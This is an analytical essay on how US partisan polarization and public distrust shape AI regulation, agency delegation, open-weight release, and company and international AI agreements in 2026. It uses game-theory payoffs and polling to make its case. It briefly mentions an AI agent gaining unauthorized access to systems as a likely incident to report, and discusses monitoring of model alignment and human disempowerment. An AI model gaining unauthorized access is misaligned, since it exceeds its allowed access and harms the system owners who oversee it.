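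Hetherington and Rudolph gave further examples in an interview about the book (Sides, 2015). Under President George W. Bush, liberals who trusted the government were much more likely than other liberals to support the Iraq war and higher defense spending. Under President Obama, low trust eroded broad support for health reform and economic stimulus. It affected support for stimulus spending but not for stimulus tax cuts, which helped Republicans get a package with nearly as many tax cuts as spending increases. The lack of an effect on tax cuts is slightly at odds with the tax-cut study, though an effect confined to liberals could be hard to see in the whole public. The stimulus example also suggests that distrust can change what a law contains without stopping it, and health reform passed too, without a single Republican vote.

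A pause in AI development is the clearest case. Olson reported that global markets dipped on the Monday after the companies endorsed one, because AI was among the few reliable sources of economic growth that year. People would have to accept a visible loss now in return for protection against a catastrophe that, if the policy works, they will never see. Those who dislike regulation would also have to set aside a principle. By contrast, most voters would notice no loss from a requirement that a handful of companies test their models, so Hetherington and Rudolph's argument, which is most relevant to strict measures, gives little reason to expect distrust to stop it.

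Surveys could test Hetherington and Rudolph's explanation by asking about AI rules with and without mentioning slower growth or higher costs. If the explanation is right, support should fall when the question mentions them, and fall furthest among people who distrust the government and dislike regulation. The pattern should shift when the presidency changes hands. If trust predicts support just as strongly among people who give up nothing, the explanation is probably wrong for AI, and trusting people may simply like government action more.

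### Agencies that legislators will not empower

AI changes faster than Congress passes laws, so a workable statute would set a goal and let an agency's specialists choose the tests and thresholds. Legislators whose voters distrust the agency have a reason to withhold that discretion. They can instead write the thresholds into the statute, where those numbers go out of date, or pass nothing. Specialists who cannot use their judgment may leave, and the agency then performs worse and gives voters more reason to distrust it.

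The scale of strictness from 0 to 10, with loss again equal to the squared distance from the best policy, shows when legislators would rather write a rigid rule than delegate to an agency. Suppose they think the best strictness for next year's models is equally likely to be 3 or 7. A statute fixed at 5 will be off by 2 either way, for a loss of 4. An agency can find out which level is right, but legislators expect it to depart from that level to suit its own views. They will delegate only if they expect it to depart by less than 2. If the best level might instead be 1 or 9, the fixed statute loses 16, and legislators will accept a departure of almost 4. So the less predictable AI is, the more legislators can distrust an agency and still delegate to it.

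David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, opposes an AI agency because he thinks any such regulator would resemble the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with long lines (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He expected models to wait for approval while Chinese developers moved ahead. Kahn replied that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them heavily.

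Having a private body do the evaluations raises the same difficulty. Anthropic suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a possible outside evaluator. Olson reported that skeptics objected to METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic and thought competitors would never accept it. Some people with Washington connections were considering setting up their own evaluators.

Recent proposals only partly fit the mechanism. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in measures ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human-level intelligence). A ban fits because it leaves an agency little to decide beyond what the ban covers. The House kill-switch bill would instead give officials broad power to judge which models are too risky.

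The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026. From January 2027 they will be writing AI rules for the Trump administration to apply, which will provide a better test of whether distrust prevents delegation. If it does, their bills should set fixed thresholds, deadlines and expiry dates, and give officials little power to fill in details. Bills on subjects where Democrats trust the responsible agency should give officials more discretion, even when the technology changes just as quickly.

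People who distrust the government may still trust particular agencies, as they do the National Weather Service. Hetherington and Rudolph told Sides that anyone who wants to solve problems through government should therefore talk about its specific agencies. The United States already has a small AI agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Biden administration created it in 2023, and it still evaluates some companies' models under Trump.

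The loss of expert staff is the hardest step to support. Subramanyam Sahoo, a fellow at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, offers a model of something similar in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026). It is set in a future in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) helps governments to allocate resources. Systems built to hold attention promote whatever causes the most outrage, so officials respond to the latest crisis and neglect prevention. Preventive agencies then lose money and skilled people, which leaves governments less able to prevent the next crisis and more inclined to let AI decide. The central equation, with Sahoo's main estimates filled in, is:

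capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*)

In Sahoo's model, the capacity of human institutions to question and change an AI's recommendations falls by 17% a year if they leave all decisions to the AI and don't use that capacity. Sahoo estimates that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or anywhere from 8 to 50 years under other assumptions.

Sahoo formally models only capacity and delegation, and acknowledges that outrage is an external input. Sahoo asserts, without equations, that experts leave agencies absorbed in crises and that present-day values become fixed in AI systems. The irreversible decline in capacity is largely built into the model, because its equation allows capacity to stay level or fall but never rise. Sahoo also checks the argument against American budgets, but says that $150 billion of preventive spending in 2007 was about 86% of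 all federal spending, which was actually in the trillions. The model has no term for public trust, so at most it illustrates how unused expertise might decay.

Evidence from real agencies would be more useful. If the argument is right, specialists should leave an agency at a higher rate after it loses authority, and that rate should rise more than it does in technical agencies that keep public support. Departures alone would prove little, because AI companies can pay the same people far more than a government does.

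### Release instead of central control

Many proposals for safe AI would keep the most capable models under the control of a few companies and governments. People who distrust both may fear abuse of that control more than misuse by the public, and so oppose limits on releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. Nobody can recall a model once others have copied it, so a government that later wanted to monitor it or shut it down would have much less power to do so.

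People can reason this way even if they accept everything the companies say about danger. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, thought Amodei was sincere when he proposed new rules in September 2026, but Baker did not want "a few humans in control of intelligence". Sacks likewise called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". Stronger warnings may not persuade them, since more powerful AI is also more dangerous in the hands of whoever controls it. Alexander's evidence that the companies believe their own warnings doesn't address this objection.

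Richard Ngo explained the objection from inside the field in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), a personal post he wrote while working at OpenAI. He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and tries to keep research and model weights from release. Ngo thinks some of this is necessary to get anything done, but that the community does more of it than most advocacy groups because it feels a special urgency, focuses on results and works mainly through elites.

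Ngo expects outsiders to judge a proposal by its effect on the balance of power, because they cannot see the motives behind it and know that people often invent good arguments to justify taking power. He counts public criticism of unreleased models and the growth of a movement for fast, open-source AI development among the ways society defends itself. These defenses can work against sound policies as well as bad ones.

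Some researchers in AI ethics, who work mainly on present harms such as discrimination, share the suspicion found among investors and the political right. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collected complaints from these researchers. Some accused safety advocates of placing sympathizers in influential posts, using advisers with conflicts of interest to shape laws, and helping companies to recruit. The paper warns against dividing the field into two camps, because the groups overlap and support many of the same policies.

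Sacks has made a narrower charge of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) called this a convenient line for people who want AI to develop faster. Amodei later replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that burden leading companies more than small ones, often by exempting developers below a certain revenue or training cost. He also wanted rules that leave room for open-weight models.

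Such exemptions largely address the fear that rules would crush start-ups, but Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley also objected that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. It could if it covered every developer, but a pause that applied only to the leaders would let others catch up.

Distrust leads people to support open models only when they distrust government as well as companies. Distrust of companies alone can lead to calls for regulation instead, as when Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Congress should pass laws because the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia could not be trusted (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Support for open release should be highest among people who distrust both, and should fall if an institution they trust takes charge of controls on the models. A survey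 testing this would also have to separate distrust from self-interest, because many businesses like open models for their low price and the freedom to adapt them.

Ngo advises safety advocates to inform the public, prevent any one group from gaining too much power, and care more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI. He also wants advocates to stop thinking that they must ensure a good outcome, since that belief leads them to try to control other people. A reviewer, writing later beneath the essay, sees little value in it as a guide to action. The reviewer thinks that in the United States, without electoral reform, AI safety will become more polarized as it becomes more prominent, however cooperatively its advocates behave. The public attention that advocates need to pass laws would then also divide the parties.

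## How domestic division affects cooperation between companies and between states

An AI company that delays a model for more safety tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a government that slows its own AI industry may fall behind one that doesn't. Either might accept the delay if it expected its rivals to do the same. Domestic politics affects that expectation, because a company's promise is easier to believe if a regulator can punish the company for breaking it, and a country's if the next government is likely to keep it.

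### Why restraint depends on expectations

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, treated safety spending as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Companies would all do better if they cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. A company cooperates, in their sense, if it maintains acceptable spending on safety, security and the study of social effects, and it can still compete in every other way. If one company cuts that spending to move faster, its rivals have a reason to cut theirs. They may all end up in much the same order as before, with more dangerous products. The argument assumes that being first brings a real advantage, which Askell and colleagues admit may be false, since latecomers can often copy the leader's work.

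As an illustration, suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the other side restrains, then:

expected payoff from restraint = 3*p*

expected payoff from racing = 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

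Restraint is better only if 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means *p* must be above one half. Each developer therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do, and two developers who both prefer mutual restraint can still end up racing because each doubts that the other will hold back.

If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice at every value of *p*. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not be enough to produce restraint in a single round. Racing alone might be worth that much if the first company to build a very powerful system could use it to overwhelm its competitors. Repeated rounds make cooperation easier, because each side can later punish the other for racing.

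Askell and colleagues list five factors that favor cooperation: trust, which is *p*, and four changes to the payoffs. In the illustration, changing any one payoff in this way by half a point lowers the trust needed for restraint.

| Change | Payoff | Restraint is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 50% |
| Mutual restraint brings more | 3 to 3.5 | 40% |
| Restraining alone costs less | 0 to 0.5 | 33% |
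| Racing alone brings less | 2 to 1.5 | 40% |
| A mutual race brings less | 1 to 0.5 | 33% |

Real companies can restrain themselves to different degrees, and they may neglect safety without meaning to. Askell and colleagues also point out that rivals may not be able to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement, especially if the agreement is vague.

### What the companies have promised

Drug companies also gain from being first, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive in established industries. An AI regulator could do the same, but only if companies expected its rules to last. Suppose a rule fines any company that races one point, and companies think the rule will be in force with probability *s*. Racing is then worth *s* less whatever the other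 company does, so restraint is better if:

*p* > (1 − *s*) / 2

If the fine is certain, restraint is the better choice at any *p* above zero. If companies think the rule has an even chance of disappearing before anyone enforces it, restraint is better only when *p* is above 25%, and with no rule at all, only when *p* is above 50%. Companies therefore depend more on trusting one another when their country's rules keep changing back and forth.

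Voluntary programs may also need the backing of a regulator. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can monitor the nuclear program and impose penalties.

The AI companies' promises of September 2026 have no such support. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies admit embedded evaluators, people from outside organizations who work inside a developer. He also called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,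 promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" without making a commitment.

Anthropic could be the first to admit evaluators because doing so probably has little downside even if nobody follows, whereas slowing down alone could have a large one. Evaluators might also raise *p* by letting rivals know whether a company keeps its safety promises. Askell and colleagues expect one company's visible cooperation to build trust and encourage others to cooperate, and a visible withdrawal to have the opposite effect. But rivals have to believe the evaluators, and the objections to METR's ties with Anthropic suggest it will be hard to find an organization everyone accepts.

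The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.) Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

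- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

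None of these layers limits how quickly a company develops a model, so the accord requires much less of companies than restraint does in the game. Although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, the accord names no common auditor or method of testing, so a careful company and a careless one could both report a successful audit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms partly as "police yourselves". The accord may still help a little, because each company now knows that its main American rivals have made the same public promise.

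Elections threaten the accord less than they would an executive order, because the companies made the promises themselves. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits them to these controls whether or not the law requires them, and states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Without such a law or regulation, a company could drop its promises if its rivals did, or if the White House lost interest.

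### Promises that have to outlast a government

Between countries, *p* depends on two things. The government that made the deal has to honor it, and so do the governments that follow. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is an 80% chance that the present American government will honor a deal on AI, and a 90% chance that the deal will survive the next change of government:

*p* = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

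Restraint is then the better choice for the foreign government, with an expected payoff of 2.16 against 1.72 for racing. If the chance of survival is only 50%, *p* falls to 0.40 and racing becomes the better choice, with 1.4 against 1.2 for restraint, even though the present American government is just as honest. If American officials realize that the other country will race, they should race too.

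The two choices are equal if the deal has a 62.5% chance of surviving a change of government. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each change, restraint remains the better choice through four changes. This calculation treats a deal that ends early as if it had never held, so it understates the value of agreements that do some good in their first few years.

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in "The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy" (2017) that party division makes American commitments less likely to last. According to the Niskanen Center's summary of the article, he expects policy to swing dramatically when a new party takes office, which would make it harder to strike deals with allies and adversaries. He also expects presidents to have more trouble with risky initiatives such as treaties, and the country to learn less from its failures because the parties disagree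 about what went wrong. A former career diplomat made a similar complaint in a 2020 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, writing that "commitments expire at the end of each administration".

Scholars have traditionally thought that democracies keep their commitments better than other countries because voters, legislatures and courts constrain their leaders. Political scientist Rachel Myrick argues in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (2026) that polarization weakens those constraints. Before the 2024 presidential election, she asked 4,000 Americans to judge how a president handled hypothetical crises with a foreign adversary. Half imagined Kamala Harris as president and half imagined Donald Trump. People tended to approve of what their own party's president did and disapprove of the same action by the other party's president, especially if they were strong partisans.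 A president who abandons an agreement would therefore probably keep their own party's support, though the experiment was about crises and didn't test this directly.

Polarization also affects the legal form of agreements. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, which usually means many votes from the other party. In 2010 the Senate approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26. Two years later a United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people failed with 61 votes in favor and 38 against. Myrick finds that presidents increasingly turn instead to executive agreements and nonbinding commitments, which don't need a two-thirds majority and are easier for a successor to leave.

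Her main case is the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. In theory, opposition at home helps a negotiator, who can tell the other side that Congress will reject anything weaker. But as the 2016 Republican primary approached, Republicans in Congress had more to gain by undermining the talks. Senator Tom Cotton wrote an open letter telling Iran's leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse any deal. Officials in the Obama White House had expected moderate Republicans to support an agreement, but they concluded it without bipartisan support, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

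The Paris climate agreement, which Obama and Biden joined without a Senate vote and Trump left, is a weaker example for AI. No other country left after the first American withdrawal, so the agreement survived an unreliable member. Countries choose their own targets under it, and many gain something from cleaner energy whatever others do. But a country that restrains its AI development alone gains nothing in the game, so it has more reason to worry about a partner leaving.

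Trump also ordered both withdrawals, which makes it hard to separate his effect from that of polarization. According to an essay for the US Social Science Research Council, many but not all studies find that polarization has spread to foreign policy. Myrick herself notes that American parties are less divided over foreign policy than parties in many other democracies, such as South Korea, Taiwan and Israel.

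### Rivals, inspections and leaders who change their minds

A dangerous rival might bring the parties together. In Foreign Policy (2019), Stephen Walt argued that American politicians felt free to sow division at home because the country was so safe, which suggests that a stronger China would make them more careful. Myrick's list of subjects on which the parties still cooperate offers some support for this, since it includes sanctions, national defense and investment in technology to compete with other great powers. But she doubts that China will reduce partisanship in general. She says in China Focus' *An Interview with Rachel Myrick* that American responses to past international crises have tended to follow existing party divisions.

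Even if rivalry with China unites the parties, it may not make restraint more likely. Agreement on the need to beat China can keep export controls and research funding stable, but it also makes a lead in AI seem more valuable. If the payoff from racing alone rises from 2 to 2.5, restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above 67%. Shared fear of AI itself would help more, because it lowers the value of a race to both countries. If both thought a mutual race was worth nothing, restraint would be better at any *p* above zero.

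Inspections can replace some trust because they make cheating easier to catch, which can raise the 80% chance that the present government honors a deal. But they do little to stop a later government from leaving openly. Even if perfect inspections raised that 80% to 100%, a 50% chance that the deal survives the next change of government would keep *p* at 0.50, and restraint would be no better than racing. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits.

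Inspections and long notice periods could still give a country time to respond before it falls far behind. If that raised the payoff from restraining alone from 0 to 0.5, restraint would require *p* to be above only 33%, so even the deal with a 50% chance of surviving would be worth keeping. The time inspections could provide depends on how quickly AI improves and whether inspectors can detect the training of a dangerous model.

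Leaders also abandon agreements without any party conflict. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, under Richard Nixon, a Republican. George W. Bush, also a Republican, withdrew from it in 2002. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 under Vladimir Putin, who had been president for most of the century. So less polarization would not guarantee that a deal lasts. But the missile treaty lasted thirty years, while the United States left the Iran deal within three, and the treaty's broader support from both parties is one plausible reason.

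### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

On September 25, 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits and do not commit either country to slowing AI development.

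For an AI incident channel between the US and China to be useful, both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thought a likely example was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to systems in either country. Gridlock could weaken the American side by blocking a reporting requirement, even if no president withdrew from the channel, because officials cannot pass on incidents that companies do not report.

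In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

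That agreement has little detail. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. According to the Czech news site Centrum.cz (*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*), China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Bessent did not say whether he meant human approval of a whole operation or of each strike, which are very different kinds of involvement.

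The agreement shows some continuity between presidents of different parties. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent described a similar principle for a wider range of military operations. But neither country has had to give up a weapon or delay an AI model, so this is weak evidence that more demanding commitments would survive a change of president.

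Rivalry between the United States and China may limit their talks more than American party politics does. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. The Commerce Department has since added restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips through data centers abroad. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

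The talks also depend heavily on the two leaders. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". They expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and nothing in the September announcement binds his successor.

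American voters were divided over international coordination before the talks began. A Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 found that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while about six in ten Republicans favored acting alone. The parties were much closer on whether regulation should put the public interest ahead of innovation, which 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans supported. The disagreement over coordination may therefore reflect views about working with other countries more than views about AI.

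The poll asked about "other countries" in general, so people may have been thinking of allies rather than China. Still, it suggests that an agreement made by a Republican president could be more likely to last than one made by a Democrat, because Democratic voters, whose party would most likely replace him, already lean toward coordination. But Myrick's experiment suggests that Democrats may like an agreement less, and Republicans may like it more, if Trump made it. Pollsters could test this by repeating the question with Trump's name attached for half of the respondents.

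## The case that the effects are small or cancel out

Skeptics accept that American parties are far apart and that few Americans trust their institutions, but they doubt that either fact affects AI policy much. Some of their arguments rest on decades of data about what Congress has passed, but others rest on a plausible mechanism and very little data. Some also conflict, since a skeptic can't consistently argue both that Congress works well enough and that gridlock is welcome because it leaves the states alone.

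### Congress still passes laws

In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew tested the common belief that Washington achieves little when one party holds the presidency and the other controls at least one chamber of Congress. He listed the important laws passed from 1946 to 1990, using journalists' end-of-session reviews and policy specialists' later judgments. Smith (1992), in *Book Review*, gives the total as 267. Congress passed an average of 13 major laws per two-year term when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers, and 12 when control was divided, according to Time's *Will a Divided Congress Mean Gridlock?*. Mayhew thought that legislators of both parties want achievements to show voters, whoever is president, and that changes in the public mood matter more than party control.

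But divided control is different from polarization. Two moderate parties can share power, and the parties of Mayhew's period were much less cohesive than today's. James Curry and Frances Lee extended this research into the polarized era in their book *The Limits of Party* (2020). They identified each congressional majority's goals from its leaders' opening speeches and from the bill numbers that leaders reserve for their priorities. In *Unified or divided government?* (2020), they report that majorities set 265 goals between 1985 and 2018. The majorities failed completely on 43% of their goals under unified government and on 49% under divided government. About 90% of laws still passed the House with majorities of both parties in favor.

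Curry and Lee (2026), in *Congress as Problem Solver*, extended the list to 312 goals through 2024. Majorities passed laws on 152 of these, only 14% of them without significant support from the minority party. In just over half, the majority started with a partisan proposal, then dropped the contentious parts to win votes.

Polarization may even force broader agreement. With few moderates left, a majority leader can rarely pass a bill by winning over just a handful of opposing members, and has to bargain with the other party's leaders, who tend to bring along most of their members or almost none. In March 2020, Senate Republicans proposed a $1 trillion pandemic relief package, Democrats added their own priorities, and the resulting CARES Act authorized $2.2 trillion. Keeping a bill narrow can also work. In 2022, sixteen senators rewrote the law on how Congress counts electoral votes, one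 of the most partisan subjects because President Trump had tried to exploit the law's ambiguities to overturn the 2020 election. They left out voting rights and campaign finance, and the bill passed as part of a large spending package. A requirement to test the most capable AI models might pass in the same way.

The main weakness of counting laws, as Smith saw, is that the count leaves out everything that failed. Twelve laws is a better record for a Congress that faced fifteen major problems than for one that faced forty. *Polarized We Govern?* (Binder 2014) therefore measures failures as a share of the agenda. It treats an issue as salient if the *New York Times* discussed it in at least four unsigned editorials during a two-year Congress, then checks whether Congress and the president acted on it. The share left unresolved rose over the postwar decades and reached 71% in 2011–12, about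 level with the previous record of 1999–2000. One newspaper's editorials are an imperfect guide to what the country needs, and sometimes the right response is to do nothing. On the other hand, Binder counted some half-measures as successes, such as a two-year highway bill in place of the usual six-year one.

In Binder's statistical model, deadlock increases as the parties move apart and as the House and Senate diverge, while the effect of divided government falls just short of statistical significance. Mayhew and Binder could therefore both be right, since the distance between the parties could matter a good deal even if it matters little which party holds which office.

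Curry and Lee's figures on bipartisan voting don't rule this out. If nearly every bill needs votes from both parties to pass, nearly every law will have them, however many bills die. Suppose 60 of 100 proposals have support in both parties in one decade and 30 do in another. Every law in both decades would be bipartisan, but the second decade would have half as many. Curry and Lee's list of party goals is better evidence because it includes failures, and they report no trend in the failure rate. However, party leaders choose those goals and may leave out the ones they expect to lose. The failure rate also depends on the period studied. The Niskanen Center's summary of an earlier paper by Curry and Lee puts it at 54% for 1993 to 2017.

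The volume of legislation is just as hard to interpret, because Congress now packs many measures into a few enormous bills. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, called the Congress that began in 2023 one of the most gridlocked on record because it passed only 34 laws in its first year. But recent Congresses have passed as many pages of legislation as those of the 1970s and 1980s, and those of 2019–20 and 2021–22 set records.

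Party control may also matter more for the biggest laws. *Divided government and the legislative productivity of congress, 1945-94* analyzes 17,663 laws and suggests that divided government cut the number of landmark laws by about 30% but had no substantive effect on the next tier of important laws. Ansolabehere and Palmer, whose data begin in 1789, associate unified control with about four more significant acts per Congress in the twentieth century, although party control doesn't explain the long-run trends. A law creating a strict licensing system for AI would probably count as a landmark, while one setting a modest testing requirement might not.

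The Congress of 2001–02 is probably the closest parallel to what many people fear for AI. It acted on all eight salient issues that arose from the attacks of September 11, but left just under half of the others unresolved. Polarization may therefore be a large obstacle to congressional action before an AI disaster but a small one afterward. Binder's data give less support to the idea that public attention itself causes deadlock. Congress failed to act on about 43% of the issues with the most editorials and 54% of those with only one, though the margins of error overlap.

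### Divisions within each party

AI doesn't fit the usual party lines very well. Among Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley wants tough rules for AI companies, while David Sacks opposes a new regulator. Some Democrats want to restrain the industry, but their party also includes donors who have invested in it and officials from states that depend on it for jobs and taxes. In polls, majorities of both parties' voters favor regulation. If disagreement over AI is greater within the parties than between them, a coalition of Hawley's allies and like-minded Democrats could pass a law that neither party would pass alone. Binder notes that Mayhew counted such cross-cutting coalitions among the forces that help Congress legislate.

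But divisions within a party also defeat bills. Curry and Lee found that every majority party with unified control of government failed on at least one of its highest priorities because its own members disagreed. President George W. Bush's plan to reform Social Security failed this way in 2005 and 2006, as President Clinton's health plan had a decade earlier. Party leaders also prefer votes that unite their members. An AI bill might have the support of 30 Democratic and 30 Republican senators, enough to end debate, and still never reach the floor because it would split the majority leader's party.

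Cross-cutting divisions don't always last. Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about climate change around 1990, before their views diverged. The populists in the two parties may also agree less than they seem to, because a senator worried about chatbots and children doesn't necessarily want limits on training new models. The current divisions give Congress an opportunity to act, but they are weak evidence that AI won't become a partisan issue.

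### Distrust as a reason to regulate

Hetherington and Rudolph's research suggests that people who distrust the government refuse to make sacrifices for its policies. But *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), by Aghion, Algan and colleagues, seems to point the other way. It compared up to 57 countries and found that those with less trust had more regulation. Differences in social trust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Countries where more people had no confidence at all in civil servants also had more regulation, even though civil servants would enforce it.

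Their model explains why people might want rules from a government they distrust. Some people grow up "civic" and others don't. An uncivic entrepreneur harms everyone else, for example by polluting, and an uncivic official takes bribes. Citizens vote on whether businesses should need permission to open. If they do, civic officials refuse everyone because they fear the harm, and civic entrepreneurs refuse to pay bribes. Only uncivic entrepreneurs who meet an uncivic official and earn enough to bribe him can open a business.

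Let α be the share of people who are civic, and suppose that each uncivic business does 1.5 units of harm, while the output of an entrepreneur is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Leaving out a tiny bonus that the model gives to civic entrepreneurs, society's total gain is:

without regulation: 0.5 − 1.5(1 − α)

with regulation: −0.375(1 − α)²

If 90% of people are civic, society gains 0.35 without regulation but has a very small loss with it, so voters choose not to regulate businesses. If only 30% are civic, society loses 0.55 without regulation and 0.18 with it. Voters then choose regulation even though they know it is corrupt, because unregulated business would be worse. They would prefer even more control, since stopping all private business would reduce the loss to zero. With these numbers, voters switch between the two policies when about 63% of people are civic.

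Regulation in turn affects trust. In a heavily regulated country, honest people earn nothing from business while dishonest people earn profits and bribes, so parents have less reason to raise civic-minded children. A country therefore tends toward one of two stable outcomes, either high trust with few rules or low trust with many rules.

Surveys support the claim that distrust increases demand for regulation. Aghion and colleagues found that people who distrusted others, companies or civil servants were more likely than their compatriots to think competition is harmful, even after accounting for income and education. In surveys from the 1990s, about 92% of Russians wanted the government to control wages, compared with fewer than half of people in English-speaking and Nordic countries. But the link between distrust and actual regulation did not hold among poor countries. Aghion and colleagues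 attribute this partly to former communist countries that had removed controls faster than trust could develop. They also acknowledge that they have not proved distrust causes regulation.

For AI, this suggests that people who distrust the companies may demand rules even if they also distrust the federal government. That fits Hetherington and Rudolph's argument if people want restrictions on others but won't make large sacrifices themselves. In that case, distrustful people should be more likely than others to support mandatory testing, but less likely to support a pause.

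But more demand for rules doesn't mean better rules. The number of steps needed to open a business measures the burden on newcomers, and it is a poor guide to whether customers are safer. In the model, regulation admits only dishonest entrepreneurs, who pay bribes. In the United States, a company would more likely avoid the rules by getting a waiver through friends in the White House. Nobody has tested the model on AI, but a government could respond to public distrust with a licensing system that careful developers obey and favored ones avoid, which would add regulation without making AI safer.

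### What a party can do for an issue

An issue that no party has adopted has few donors and no place in anyone's campaign. A party that adopts AI safety could provide money, activists and voters, and it could legislate when it next won power. Competition could also push both parties to act, as it may have done on crime in 1968, when large majorities of both voted for the same law. Advocates who insist on staying neutral may give up these advantages and get nothing in return.

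In an online forum exchange about AI risk, one commenter called avoiding polarization "a fool's game" because polarization wins over half the population and may bring victory within a year. Another replied that winning only half would be dangerously bad, because it would make researchers feel important without being enough to pass the policies they need, and the movement might come to depend on the problem it was supposed to solve. A third person could hardly think of an issue that truly crossed party lines. Someone answered that such issues are hard to name because people stop arguing about them once they agree.

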